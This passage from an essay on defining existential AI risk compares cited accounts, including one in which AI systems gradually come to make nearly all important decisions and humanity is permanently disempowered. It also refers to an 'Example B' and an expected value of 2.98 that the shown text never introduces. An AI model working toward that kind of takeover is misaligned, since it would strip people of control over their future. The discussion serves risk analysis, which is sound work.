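*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in mostly descriptive terms, as the risk of widespread, significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It defines existential risk in evaluative terms, as the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's long-term potential. But a desired dystopia could begin without deaths or disorder, so it might be existential without being catastrophic, unless harm includes the loss of a better future.

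Kulveit and colleagues extend the concept to a world without a dictator. In what they call relative disempowerment, the economy grows quickly and people may live as well as they do now, but AI systems gradually come to make nearly all the important decisions. Almost all economic activity might eventually consist of calculations that no human understands or cares about. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of potential because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Neither the termination definition nor the simple-state definition would apply, because people would survive and there would be more computation than ever.

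Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose that we stop looking for a single outcome and treat existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints". Their October 2026 paper has three:

- human extinction, when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains
- irreversible collapse, when civilisation permanently loses the capacity it needs for a viable human future
- permanent disempowerment, when humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it

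These endpoints can overlap, so the chance of avoiding all three depends on how often they occur together. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all three could be as low as 70%, if no history leads to more than one, or as high as 90%, if the same histories lead to all three. If the endpoints are independent, it is 0.9³, or about 73%.

The proposal also conflicts with the expected-value definition on Example B. Sienicki and Sienicki treat an endpoint as an event, and a probability as a description of our uncertainty about whether it will happen. A low chance of recovery therefore doesn't make a collapse irreversible, and centuries without recovery don't prove that it is. To show that a loss is permanent, one has to explain why recovery will remain impossible. It is useful to ask for such an explanation from anyone who predicts a permanent dictatorship.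 But people deciding whether to resist a takeover can't wait for proof that escape is impossible, so the expected value of 2.98 is more informative for them.

A list of endpoints shows what kind of loss has occurred, which a single number can't do, but it still requires value judgements. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that someone has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A human dictator is a hard case because humanity as a whole still controls its future if one of its members does. Whether everyone else has been permanently disempowered depends on how the definition treats the distribution of influence, which the paper leaves for each assessment to specify.
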